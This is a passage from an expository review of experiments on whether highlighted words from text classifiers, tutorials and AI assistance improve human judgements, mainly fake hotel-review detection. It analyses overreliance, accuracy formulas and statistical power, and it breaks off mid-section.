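# How tutorials, task familiarity and distribution shift change the effect of highlighted words on human decisions

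## What highlights show, and how experiments measure their effect

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews. For many classifiers, it is possible to work out which words contributed most to a prediction, and an interface can highlight those words for a person making the same judgement. Interest in highlights comes largely from settings such as bail decisions, where a person makes the final decision for legal and ethical reasons. Highlights might help people notice evidence they would otherwise have missed and recognise when a prediction rests on something irrelevant.

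Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether highlighting words improves people's decisions. Some of the differences may come from whether people had training before the task, whether they already knew what good evidence looks like in that task, and whether the texts they judged resembled the model's training data. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used linear models or early neural networks. Comparing them requires care about what a highlight contains and what an accuracy figure can show.

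### How word weights become highlights

The simplest classifier in this research is a linear model over a bag of words. A bag of words is a list of counts: the program ignores word order and records only how often each word in its vocabulary occurs in the text. Training gives every word a weight *w* and adds one constant, *b*. To classify a new text, the program multiplies each count *x* by that word's weight and sums the results:

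score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sign of the score determines the predicted class. Ott, Choi and colleagues applied this rule to hotel reviews in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). They took genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and paid online workers a dollar each to invent others. They chose the weights with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups of data. Their classifiers reached nearly 90% accuracy. In the best one, which also used word pairs and psychological word categories, "chicago", "my", "luxury" and "husband" were among the strongest signs of an invented review, while "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small" pointed to a genuine one.

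In an invented example, the model might weight the words in "My husband loved Chicago, though the bathroom was small" at −0.6 for "my", −0.3 for "husband", −0.9 for "chicago", +0.5 for "bathroom", +0.4 for "small" and zero for the rest. If *b* is also zero, the score is −0.9, so the model labels the sentence deceptive.

To highlight a text, the program ranks its words by the absolute size of their weights and marks the top few. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) marked the top ten, using red for words associated with deceptive reviews, green for words associated with genuine ones, and darker shades for larger weights. These highlights are signed because the color shows which way each word counted. Unsigned highlights would put all ten words in shades of one color, such as blue, so the reader would learn only that those words mattered.

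The colours of signed highlights can suggest the model's answer even when no label is on the screen. In the example above, a reader sees three red words and two green ones, the darkest of them red, and can guess the answer. The guess can be wrong, because ten words leave out the rest of the sum. Part of any benefit from signed highlights may therefore come from this hint about the prediction.

A neural network has no single weight per word, so LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a small linear model to the network's outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed, records the network's output for each copy, and fits the linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as signed highlights. Attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 inside networks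 such as BERT (a language model from 2018), can also rank the words, but they have no sign, so they give only unsigned highlights.

### Emulating and discovering

How a reader can use a highlighted word depends on where the correct answers come from. Lai and colleagues distinguish two modes. In the emulating mode, people supply the correct answers, as when crowdworkers label the objects in photographs, and the model learns to imitate them. In the discovering mode, the correct answers come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant reoffended or whether a reviewer had ever stayed at the hotel, so a model can find patterns that people do not know about or that contradict their beliefs.

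"Chicago" is an example of such a pattern. People who imagine a hotel stay tend to mention the city by name, while real guests mention specific places, but few readers would work that out from a red highlight on the word. Highlighted pronouns are even harder to interpret. Earlier research on lying had linked deception to fewer first-person singular words, but Ott and colleagues found more of them in the invented reviews, possibly because the writers were trying to sound as if they had been there.

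The distinction between emulating and discovering tasks is one of degree, and it depends on the person as well as the task. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, note that judging the sentiment of an English review may be easy for a native speaker and hard for someone else. They also point out that if people define the correct answers, as in emulating tasks, human accuracy is 100% by definition, and it is unclear what it would mean for assistance to improve it. Partly for this reason, experiments on assistance tend to use discovering tasks, so many of them test highlights where the highlights are hardest to interpret.

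### The standard experiment and its measures

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and keep the other for testing. They recruit people online, assign each person to one form of assistance or to none, and ask everyone to classify a sample of the test items. Real-time assistance is anything from the model that people see while they decide, such as highlights or predicted labels. The researchers then measure the accuracy of people working unaided, of the model alone, and of people with assistance.

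The gain from assistance is assisted accuracy minus unaided accuracy. The gap to the AI is assisted accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the same items, and it is usually negative. Some papers call this gap "accuracy gain", which is easy to confuse with the gain from assistance. If both are positive, there is complementary performance, meaning that assisted people are more accurate than either unaided people or the model alone. Liu and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of challenging prediction tasks and found that assisted people typically do better than unaided people but worse than the model.

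To see how people used the assistance, which neither subtraction shows, one has to separate the items the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *A* the rate at which people agree with the model when it is right, and *O* the rate at which they agree with it when it is wrong. Overreliance, which is following the model when it is wrong, is then *O*, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right, is 1 − *A*.

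In a task with two classes these numbers determine assisted accuracy completely. The model is right on a share *a* of the items, and there a person is right exactly when they agree with it, which contributes a × A. On the remaining 1 − a the model is wrong. Since only one other answer exists, a person who disagrees must be right, which contributes (1 − a) × (1 − O). Adding the two:

assisted accuracy = a × A + (1 − a) × (1 − O)

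With three or more classes the formula fails, because a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same identity, writing accuracy as correct adherence plus correct overrides. They mainly criticize the field for confusing reliance with decision quality, a problem the formula makes easy to see. Suppose an intervention increases people's agreement with the model by *d* percentage points, equally on right and wrong predictions. People are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but their accuracy still rises by (2a − 1) × d, where *a* is the model's accuracy, as long as the model is better than chance. With a model that is right 87% of the time, every extra point of indiscriminate agreement adds 0.74 points of accuracy.

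The same overall rate of agreement with a model can lead to very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model with 66.7% accuracy whose users follow it 66.7% of the time. The users' own accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they override only correct answers, to 100%, if they override only errors.

The formula also gives a condition for complementary performance. Assisted people beat the model only if (1 − a) × (1 − O) is larger than a × (1 − A), meaning that they correct more errors than they introduce. To beat a model with 87% accuracy, they would have to override wrong predictions at almost seven times the rate at which they override right ones.

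More recent work has moved towards separate reporting. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends it based on three studies. In one, showing people the AI's prediction raised their accuracy, but adding an explanation raised only their confidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures in use, points out that people who do well by accepting all of an accurate system's advice are merely complying with it.

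*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance more strictly, counting a case only if the person first gave the right answer alone, then saw wrong advice and switched to it. O also includes people who would have made the same mistake without advice. If people would be guessing without advice, that is about half of them. The stricter definition requires an experiment that collects an answer before showing any advice. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer designs without that step because many real decisions have no separate first answer and because people may cling to whatever they said first. Most highlight experiments don't collect a first answer, so they can report O and A but not the stricter measure, and an O of 50% should be read as the level expected from guessing.

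### The hotel-review experiment of 2019

The puzzle comes from an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half genuine and half invented, from a collection started by Ott and colleagues. A linear SVM trained on 80% of the reviews classified the remaining 320 with 87% accuracy.

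An earlier study suggested that people would find the task hard. Ott and colleagues asked three students to judge whether each of 160 reviews was deceptive, and the students judged 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% correctly. All three tended to believe the reviews, and one called fewer than 12% of them deceptive.

Lai and Tan recruited 80 people per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person judged 20 reviews, and every test review received five judgements in each condition. Participants earned about a dollar plus a small bonus for each correct answer. Before they began, everyone worked through three reviews from the training data in the same interface and saw the correct answer after each one, according to the appendix.

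Lai and Tan used unsigned highlights, which don't show the direction of a word's weight, so as not to reveal the predicted label. One group saw the ten most heavily weighted words in a single colour, and another saw them in graded shades of blue, which they call a heatmap. Other groups saw two similar reviews from the training data with their true labels, the model's predicted label, or some combination. The table gives their reported results in per cent.

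| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement when model right (A) | Agreement when model wrong (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1 | – | – |
| Two similar reviews | 54.4 | – | – |
| Highlights, one colour | 55.9 | – | – |
| Highlights, shaded | 57.6 | – | – |
| Predicted label | 61.9 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| Label and randomly placed highlights | 69.3 | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7 | 75.5 | 69.8 |
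| Label and shaded highlights | 72.5 | 79.4 | 74.1 |
| Label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6 | 81.1 | 69.8 |
| Model alone | 87.0 | – | – |

Unaided people identified fake reviews at chance level. Highlights alone raised accuracy by 4.8 points when they used one colour and 6.5 points when they were shaded. Both gains were statistically significant, with no significant difference between them. The predicted label alone raised accuracy by 10.8 points. The label and shaded highlights together raised it by 21.4 points, which was still 14.5 points below the AI. Participants could have reached 87% by following the label every time, without understanding anything about fake reviews.

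From the last two columns, the formula gives 0.87 × 79.4 + 0.13 × 25.9 = 72.4 for label and shaded highlights, close to the reported 72.5. Compared with the label alone, the highlights raised agreement with correct predictions by 14.3 points and agreement with wrong predictions by 14.1. The difference between A and O, a rough measure of how well people told good predictions from bad, rose only from 5.1 points to 5.3. So the 10.6-point gain in accuracy came almost entirely from people following the model more often.

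These values of O are uncertain because the model was wrong on only about 42 test reviews. Each value rests on roughly 208 judgements per condition, with a standard error of about 3 points. Two other results in the same paper support the same conclusion. Showing random highlights with the label raised accuracy by 7.4 points over the label alone, which is most of the gain from real highlights. And when Lai and Tan falsely told people that the model was only 50% accurate, people's accuracy still rose from 61.9% to 70.1%. Almost any added detail seems to have made people more willing to follow the prediction. However, people agreed with the prediction significantly more often with real highlights than with random ones (78.7% against 73.4% overall), so the content of the highlights had some effect.

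Compliance can't explain the results in the rows without a label. People in those groups saw words highlighted by a model that was right 87% of the time, yet they did barely better than chance. Lai and Tan suspected that even this small gain depended on the three practice reviews. One of those was deceptive and had many highlighted instances of "my", and a participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards. Without practice, a reader would know that "my" mattered but not whether it suggested a deceptive or a genuine review. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every group saw the practice reviews. Lai and Tan proposed tutorials as a next step. They also thought that people's prior intuition about a task and the model's performance probably influence how people interpret highlights.

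### Moderators, and why they are hard to detect

Each of these proposals concerns a moderator, which is a condition that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Training moderates the effect of highlights if highlights do more (or less) for trained people than for untrained people. It isn't enough that training helps. The evidence for a moderator is therefore a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. The accuracies in this table are invented.

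| | No highlights | Highlights | Effect of highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52% | 56% | +4 points |
| Training | 57% | 69% | +12 points |

The interaction is 12 − 4 = 8 points, and calculating it requires all four cells. A study that compared only the two groups with highlights would report a difference of 13 points (69 against 56), but training adds 5 of those points even without highlights.

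Comparisons between separate studies are even weaker evidence, because the studies differ in many ways at once. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice pulled accuracy 17.2 points below baseline among non-experts judging art, and 7.1 points below baseline among professionals in dermatology. The paper calls this contrast descriptive only, because both the task and the participants changed, so it doesn't establish that expertise protects people. Much of the disagreement over highlights also rests on different results from different tasks.

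Even a properly designed four-cell experiment can easily miss a real moderator. The illustrative arithmetic below uses the 2019 study's figures of 80 people per cell, 20 items per person, and accuracy near 60%.

1. Each cell holds 80 × 20 = 1,600 judgements. If all of them are independent, the standard error of the cell's accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,600) = 0.0122, or 1.22 points.
2. A simple contrast subtracts one cell from another. The variances add, so its standard error is √2 × 1.22 = 1.73 points.
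3. An interaction involves four cells, and its standard error is √4 × 1.22 = 2.45 points.
4. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power). That is 4.9 points for the simple contrast and 6.9 points for the interaction.

An experiment of this size can reliably detect an effect of highlights if it is at least about 5 points, and a moderator if it changes that effect by at least about 7 points. The shaded highlights in the 2019 study had an effect of 6.5 points. A moderator that halved that effect would produce an interaction of about 3.3 points, which the experiment would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 350 people in each of the four cells.

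These figures are optimistic because they include only sampling error in independent judgements. Some people are better at the task than others, so 20 answers from one person carry less information than 20 answers from 20 people. If the standard deviation of true ability between people is 10 points (again an invented figure), the detectable effects grow to about 6.5 points for the contrast and 9 for the interaction.

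In experiments of this size, highlights can have a statistically significant effect in one group but not in another even when the two effects are similar. Suppose that highlights raise accuracy by 4 points in one group and by 3 points in another, each with a standard error of 1.73. Only the 4-point effect is significant, but the effects differ by just 1 point, with a standard error of 2.45, so the results do not show that highlights work only in the first group. For the same reason, a non-significant interaction in an experiment with 80 people per cell is only weak evidence that the moderator makes no difference.

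## Tutorials that teach the model's word patterns before the task

Highlights can show readers which class a model connects with each word without explaining why. Lai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fake review that begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" Seven of its highlighted words are red, the color for words the model connects with fake reviews ("ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "i", "my" and "will"), and three are green ("on", "that" and "very"). A reader may well doubt that "chicago" suggests an invented stay, because people who really stayed in the city also write about it.

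A reader who doesn't know why a word usually signals a fake review also can't tell when to ignore it. Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel could be a specific comparison with another city. Someone who understood the reason for the pattern would discount the word there. Real-time highlights make the reason hard to work out, because people see them one review at a time while already deciding. Lai and colleagues therefore moved part of the explanation into a tutorial, which people complete before the decisions that count.

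### How the tutorials work

The simplest tutorial was a page of six guidelines, paraphrased from earlier papers on fake reviews. According to the guidelines, fake reviews focus more on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and contain more emotional words, verbs, superlatives and phrases like "what a lovely day". Genuine reviews have more concrete and spatial detail, such as a small bathroom. Participants had to keep the page open for at least 30 seconds.

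The other tutorials used ten reviews from the training data. For each review, participants first chose "genuine" or "deceptive", then saw the true label, the model's label and the signed highlights for at least ten seconds. Lai and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the ten reviews: at random, with a method called SP-LIME, and with a new method based on spaced repetition. Education research has found that people remember material better if they see it again after a delay. A fifth tutorial showed the guidelines before and after the spaced-repetition examples.

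SP-LIME comes from the same 2016 paper as LIME. It looks for a small set of examples that covers the words the model relies on most. Let Wᵢⱼ be the absolute weight of word j in review i, or zero if the word is not among that review's ten highlights. The overall importance of word j across the n training reviews is

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

Write 1(…) for a quantity that equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. SP-LIME chooses a set S of at most ten reviews that maximises

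Σⱼ Iⱼ × 1(word j has a highlight in at least one review in S)

Under this objective a word earns its full importance the first time it appears, and repeating it earns nothing. The spaced-repetition objective rewards the repetition instead. It arranges the reviews in a sequence and maximises

Σⱼ Iⱼ × 1(last position of word j − first position of word j ≥ 3)

A toy example with three words and five reviews makes the difference visible. The weights are invented.

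| Review | chicago | my | bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Importance | √2.7 = 1.64 | √1.2 = 1.10 | √1.0 = 1.00 |

Suppose the tutorial has room for four reviews. SP-LIME builds its set greedily, adding whichever review raises the score most. Review A comes first because it adds 1.64 + 1.10 = 2.74 (D would add the same). Review B then adds 1.00 for "bathroom", which brings the score to 3.74. These two reviews cover all three words, so the other two can't raise the score, and no set of four scores higher than A, B, C, E.

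That sequence scores 0 for spaced repetition, because only the first and last of the four places are three positions apart, and the reviews there, A and E, have no word in common. The sequence A, B, E, D scores 2.74, the highest possible, because "chicago" and "my" appear in both the first and last reviews. "Bathroom" also appears twice, but in neighbouring reviews, so it adds nothing to the score.

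The greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible SP-LIME score. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a review never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Spaced repetition breaks this condition. In the toy example, placing D last adds nothing by itself but adds 2.74 points if A is already first.

### Results without later assistance

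Lai and colleagues first asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud while using four of the tutorials. All eight who had guidelines remembered and applied a couple of the rules. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven relied on memorising words or matching patterns ("My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive", as one put it), and all 12 were confused about why the model had marked particular words. Some made up reasons to help them remember. A few worked out something close to the guidelines, such as that a fake review contained nothing specific.

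Three preregistered experiments followed, each with 480 people from Mechanical Turk, 80 per condition. Every participant judged 20 random test reviews for $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer. The linear SVM behind the tutorials classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly.

The first experiment compared the five tutorials with a control group that had no training. This made the comparison cleaner than in the 2019 experiment, where even the control group practised on three reviews. Nobody had any assistance while deciding. Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%, and every tutorial group was more accurate than the control group. Only the differences for random examples (p = 0.007) and guidelines (p = 0.018) were statistically significant, though the combined tutorial came close to significance (p = 0.10).

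No tutorial differed significantly from any other, though the test corrected for all 15 possible pairs of groups, which makes it harder for any single comparison to reach significance. The results therefore don't show that random examples work better than carefully selected ones, or that either selection algorithm works better than picking reviews at random. About 90% of participants with the combined tutorial called it useful, the highest share of any group, but they were no more accurate than the other groups.

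The experiment also doesn't show what people learned from the example tutorials, which combined practice, correct answers and highlights. No group practised with correct answers alone, so some or all of the gain could have come from seeing ten labelled reviews. The benefit may also be unreliable, since training without later assistance did not help in a 2021 study by Liu, Lai and Tan.

### Results with highlights

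Lai and colleagues suspected that people could not remember enough after a short tutorial, so in the second experiment they gave everyone the combined tutorial and varied the assistance during the decisions. One group had no assistance, one had unsigned highlights, and one had signed highlights. Three more groups had signed highlights and the predicted label, with or without access to the guidelines and a statement that the model was about 86% accurate.

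Unsigned highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over no assistance (p = 0.67). Signed highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, significantly higher than with unsigned highlights or no assistance. No addition to signed highlights, including the predicted label, significantly raised accuracy further.

Lai and colleagues conclude that the tutorials are useful mainly because they let people do well without seeing the model's answer, which leaves more of the decision to the person. They base this partly on the 2019 experiment, where people without a tutorial needed the predicted label to reach a similar accuracy. However, the 2019 highlights were unsigned, while the later participants had both a tutorial and coloured words. Everyone in the second experiment had the tutorial, so the colours alone could explain the improvement.

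The third experiment did include untrained participants, who made up half the sample. The other half went through the spaced-repetition examples. Each half was split among three kinds of highlight: the SVM's signed weights, signed highlights that LIME computed for BERT, and unsigned highlights from BERT's attention. Training improved accuracy (p < 0.001) and accounted for 4.9% of the variance in people's scores. This implies a gain of at least roughly 4.7 points (2 × √0.049 × 10.7), because scores on 20 reviews vary by chance alone with a standard deviation of about 10.7 points.

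The kind of highlight mattered more, accounting for 13% of the variance. People did best with the SVM's highlights (about 70% after training), then with LIME's, and worst with attention. BERT was nonetheless the more accurate model (90.9% against 86.3%). One possible reason is that BERT's important words vary more from review to review, which makes them harder to learn from a ten-review tutorial. Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, found that BERT's important words were generally more diverse than a linear SVM's.

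### Does training change the effect of highlights?

The third experiment shows that training helps people who have highlights. Testing whether training makes highlights more effective requires all four combinations of training and highlights. Lai and colleagues did not run all four in a single experiment, but the first and third experiments together cover them and used the same spaced-repetition method, SVM and payment.

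| | No highlights (experiment 1) | SVM highlights (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Below the trained group, not significantly | Below the trained group |
| Spaced-repetition examples | About 60% | About 70% |

Training had a significant effect in the third experiment, which used highlights, but for this tutorial it did not in the first, which had none. An identical effect of training in both experiments could easily have produced this pattern, because the third had much more statistical power. The first compared 80 people with 80 and corrected for 15 comparisons. The third compared 240 with 240 by pooling all three kinds of highlight, which reduces the standard error of the difference from about 1.7 points to about 1.0.

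The columns also come from separate samples rather than a single randomised experiment, so any difference between the people who signed up for each experiment becomes part of the apparent interaction. Lai and colleagues make only qualitative comparisons with the 2019 results for this reason, and the same caution applies between their own experiments. The first and second experiments both included a group with the combined tutorial and no assistance, and accuracy was near 60% in both, so the samples were probably not very different. But a match between two rounded figures can't rule out a difference of two or three points, and an interaction might be no bigger than that.

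In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a proper four-cell experiment in another field. They taught 336 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. Everyone attended an hour's lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then diagnosed 30 scans. For a random half, the workshop cases came with an AI's output: a green outline around the suspicious nodule, an estimated probability of cancer and seven measured features. Half of the participants, chosen at random and independently of the workshop split, saw the same kind of output while diagnosing the 30 scans. The AI was right on 25 of them.

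| | No AI during diagnosis | AI during diagnosis | Effect of AI during diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% | +7.7 points |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% | +10.3 points |

Training with the AI's output improved accuracy by 3.2 points among people who then worked alone and by 5.8 points among people who had the AI. This interaction of 2.6 points is in the direction that advocates of tutorials would expect, but its standard error is about 1.7 points, calculated from the standard errors that He and colleagues report, so the data are also compatible with no interaction. Every participant had a workshop, so the experiment compares two kinds of training and can't show what highlights do for people with no training.

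### Signed highlights as a disguised label

The colours of signed highlights hint at the model's answer, so people in the hotel-review experiments could have copied it without understanding the words. The results of the second experiment fit this explanation. Adding the label to signed highlights made no significant difference, perhaps because the colours already revealed the answer. Removing the colours eliminated the benefit, even though participants had just read the guidelines and seen ten reviews with coloured words. If they had learned which way "my" and "Chicago" count, they could have worked out the missing colours themselves, at least for the most common words.

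The size of the gain is also compatible with copying. If people agree with an 86.3% accurate model at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, agreeing 64% of the time gives them an accuracy of 60%, and agreeing 78% of the time gives them 70%. A 14-point increase in indiscriminate agreement would therefore be enough to explain the whole gain from signed highlights.

Two findings count against pure copying, though neither settles the matter. In the second experiment, people trusted the model's correct predictions significantly more than its incorrect ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who ignored the model and was right 60% of the time would agree with 60% of its correct predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. People also did worse with LIME's highlights for BERT than with the SVM's highlights, even though LIME's were signed and BERT was the better model. If people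 had only copied the model's answers, they should have done better with BERT. But LIME only approximates BERT, so its ten coloured words may have been a less reliable hint about BERT's answer than the SVM's weights were about the SVM's.

The tutorials may even have encouraged people to copy the model. The model had correctly classified all ten reviews that the selection methods happened to choose as examples. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the model's higher accuracy on its own training data, since neither selection formula depends on whether a prediction is right. If the model had been only as accurate on the training reviews as on the test reviews, it would have classified ten randomly chosen reviews correctly about 23% of the time (0.863¹⁰). People who have seen the model get all ten examples right have good reason to follow it and no way of knowing which highlights to distrust.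 Later researchers have tried tutorials that include the model's errors or warn about its limits.

Lai and colleagues find it more hopeful that 26 of the 320 people with signed highlights (8.1%) beat the model on their 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. But on such a short test, people can beat the model by copying most of its answers and getting lucky. Someone who followed the model on 19 reviews and overrode it on one chosen at random would beat it if that review was one of its errors, which would happen 13.7% of the time.

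*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) gives more recent reason to take copying seriously. It reports a preregistered experiment with 752 people who had relevant information that the AI lacked. Showing them the AI's reasoning, whether brief or extensive, made them agree with its recommendations more and use their own information less. The reasoning persuaded them, though it is usually meant to help people judge when to disagree.

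One way to reduce the problem is to give an explanation that doesn't reveal the answer. In one condition of a nutrition task in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), participants read a fact, such as that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates, but saw no recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. Signed highlights are harder to separate from the prediction because the model adds up the coloured weights to reach it.

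The other way is to count agreement separately for right and wrong predictions, as He and colleagues did. Among novices who had the AI during diagnosis, those who had also trained with it agreed with its correct predictions more often than those who had not (84.5% against 77.2%), and with its wrong predictions about as often (34.5% against 33.3%). In the 2019 hotel-review experiment, by contrast, adding highlights to the label raised both rates by about 14 points. So training with an AI's annotations can improve people's use of its later advice without making them more likely to accept its mistakes. However, the evidence on wrong predictions comes from only five misclassified scans, and the statistical tests treat thousands of judgements from 168 people as independent.

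### What people keep when the explanations are gone

If a tutorial teaches people something, they should still know it after the explanations disappear. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the same collection of hotel reviews, but measured knowledge of the model rather than accuracy at spotting fakes. Participants guessed how the model would classify a review, then had three minutes to edit it so that the model became less confident in its prediction. The edits could not change the experience the review described. Participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not add a made-up complaint about rude staff.

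After each edit, participants saw the model's new prediction and confidence. In the training rounds, most groups also saw highlights, which updated as they typed. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews, so that people had little time to forget. Arora and colleagues recount that participants in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal had found it difficult to remember what they learned until a separate test phase. The session covered 20 training and 10 test reviews in 90 minutes. The 173 participants, about 25 per group, each tried an average of 225 versions of the reviews.

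The table shows how often people guessed the model's prediction correctly and how far, on average, they reduced its confidence.

| Model and explanation during training | Correct guesses (%) | Reduction in training rounds (points) | Reduction in test rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, none | 53.1 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear model, its own word weights | 54.5 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
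| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, weights from a linear imitation | 60.5 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, the same weights plus word lists | 55.7 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

(Integrated gradients is another method of scoring words in a neural network. The linear imitation is a simple model that Arora and colleagues trained to reproduce BERT's predictions on about 13,700 further reviews.)

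No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, even for the linear model, whose weights fully describe how it works. Knowing that a few words count towards "fake" is evidently not enough to predict the combined weight of a hundred others.

Editing is a more sensitive measure, and most of the benefit on it disappeared when the highlights were removed. The linear model's weights gave people an estimated advantage of 13.8 points during training and 2.9 points afterwards. Arora and colleagues call the remaining advantage statistically significant at the 5% level, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0. LIME did not help in either phase.

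The exception was the group that saw both highlights and lists of the 20 words that counted most towards each class across all reviews. They still outperformed the BERT control group by 14.3 points in the test rounds (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9), and about one in five of their edits used a listed word. A short general list seems easier to remember than patterns scattered over individual reviews. This fits the interviews by Lai and colleagues, in which everyone who had guidelines could recall some of them. However, guidelines had no clear advantage over examples in their accuracy results.

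People may also retain false information. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Don't Be Fooled*, an August 2024 experiment in which 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person judged six photographs alone, then 12 with or without an AI's help, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always correct. One group saw only the advice, one also saw a correct explanation written by GPT-4o, and one saw the advice with an explanation that described features of the wrong style. The explanations were up to three sentences of text, so the results apply only indirectly to highlights.

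| Group | With AI (%) | Afterwards, alone (%) | Change from first test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 60.8 | 51.3 | −2.9 |
| Advice only | 87.9 | 65.4 | +13.8 |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5 | 72.5 | +13.7 |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0 | 63.3 | +11.2 |

The accuracy figures offer little support for Spitzer and colleagues' claim that incorrect explanations had a misinformation effect, damaging people's ability to do the task alone. In the final test, the group with incorrect explanations scored 9.2 points below the group with correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). Most of that gap existed before anyone had seen an explanation. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final score gives first-test scores of about 52% for the incorrect group and 59% for the correct group, a gap of nearly 7 points. The two groups' improvements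 differ by only 2.5 points. With 40 people per group and six photographs each, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more, so a smaller harm remains possible.

The descriptions of each style that participants wrote at the end give better evidence of harm. A language model graded them, and its grades agreed well with those of two human graders. The group with incorrect explanations averaged 54.6%, significantly below the 62.4% of the group that saw only the advice. People had apparently absorbed some of the false reasons. Incorrect explanations also led to significantly lower accuracy than correct ones during the assisted phase.

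In the same experiment, people who saw only the correct answers improved as much as people who also saw correct explanations. He and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment with 240 novices. One group trained on cases that showed the nodule's location and the probability of cancer but not the other measured features. That group still did better on later unaided cases than a group whose training had no AI output (82.4% against 77.8%). Both results make it more likely that some of what people learned from the hotel-review tutorials came from the labelled examples and not from the highlights.

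A third group in that experiment had full AI assistance for the first 15 scans and none for the last 15. Its accuracy on the unaided scans was 87.7%, almost 10 percentage points higher than that of the group that never had AI. Assistance during the task can thus also serve as a tutorial.

Help from an AI doesn't always improve people's later work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had an AI's help with 12 fraction problems then solved fewer problems alone, and skipped more, than people who never had help. Part of that gap may come from the rule for excluding participants, since people with weak arithmetic could avoid exclusion by submitting the AI's answers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by contrast, found a modest benefit that carried over to questions answered without the AI. Those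 questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, so the paper doesn't call the benefit learning.

He and colleagues suggest that the results differ because some assistance lets people skip the task. A chatbot can supply an answer to copy, whereas the novices still had to diagnose the scan themselves. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with this in two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 people. Participants later did better on their own if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had only supplied the next move. These are correlations, and people who ask for explanations may already be better at such games.

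Feedback may matter as much as effort. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. The person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants saw explanations and learned whether their answers were right, but tended to do worse when participants saw explanations without feedback. Lai and colleagues' example tutorials provided both explanations and feedback, but the feedback stopped when the real decisions began.

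## Why a highlight may need prior knowledge of the task

Tutorials try to teach people what the highlighted words mean. In some tasks people already know this, which may be one reason highlights help in some experiments and not others. The argument for this view is specifically about using highlights to notice that the model is wrong.

### The argument

The argument has three premises.

1. A highlight shows that the model gave a word weight in its prediction.
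2. To judge from the highlight whether the prediction is right, a person has to know whether the word is good evidence in this text.
3. The highlight does not contain that knowledge.

Highlights therefore help people find the model's errors only if people bring the knowledge themselves.

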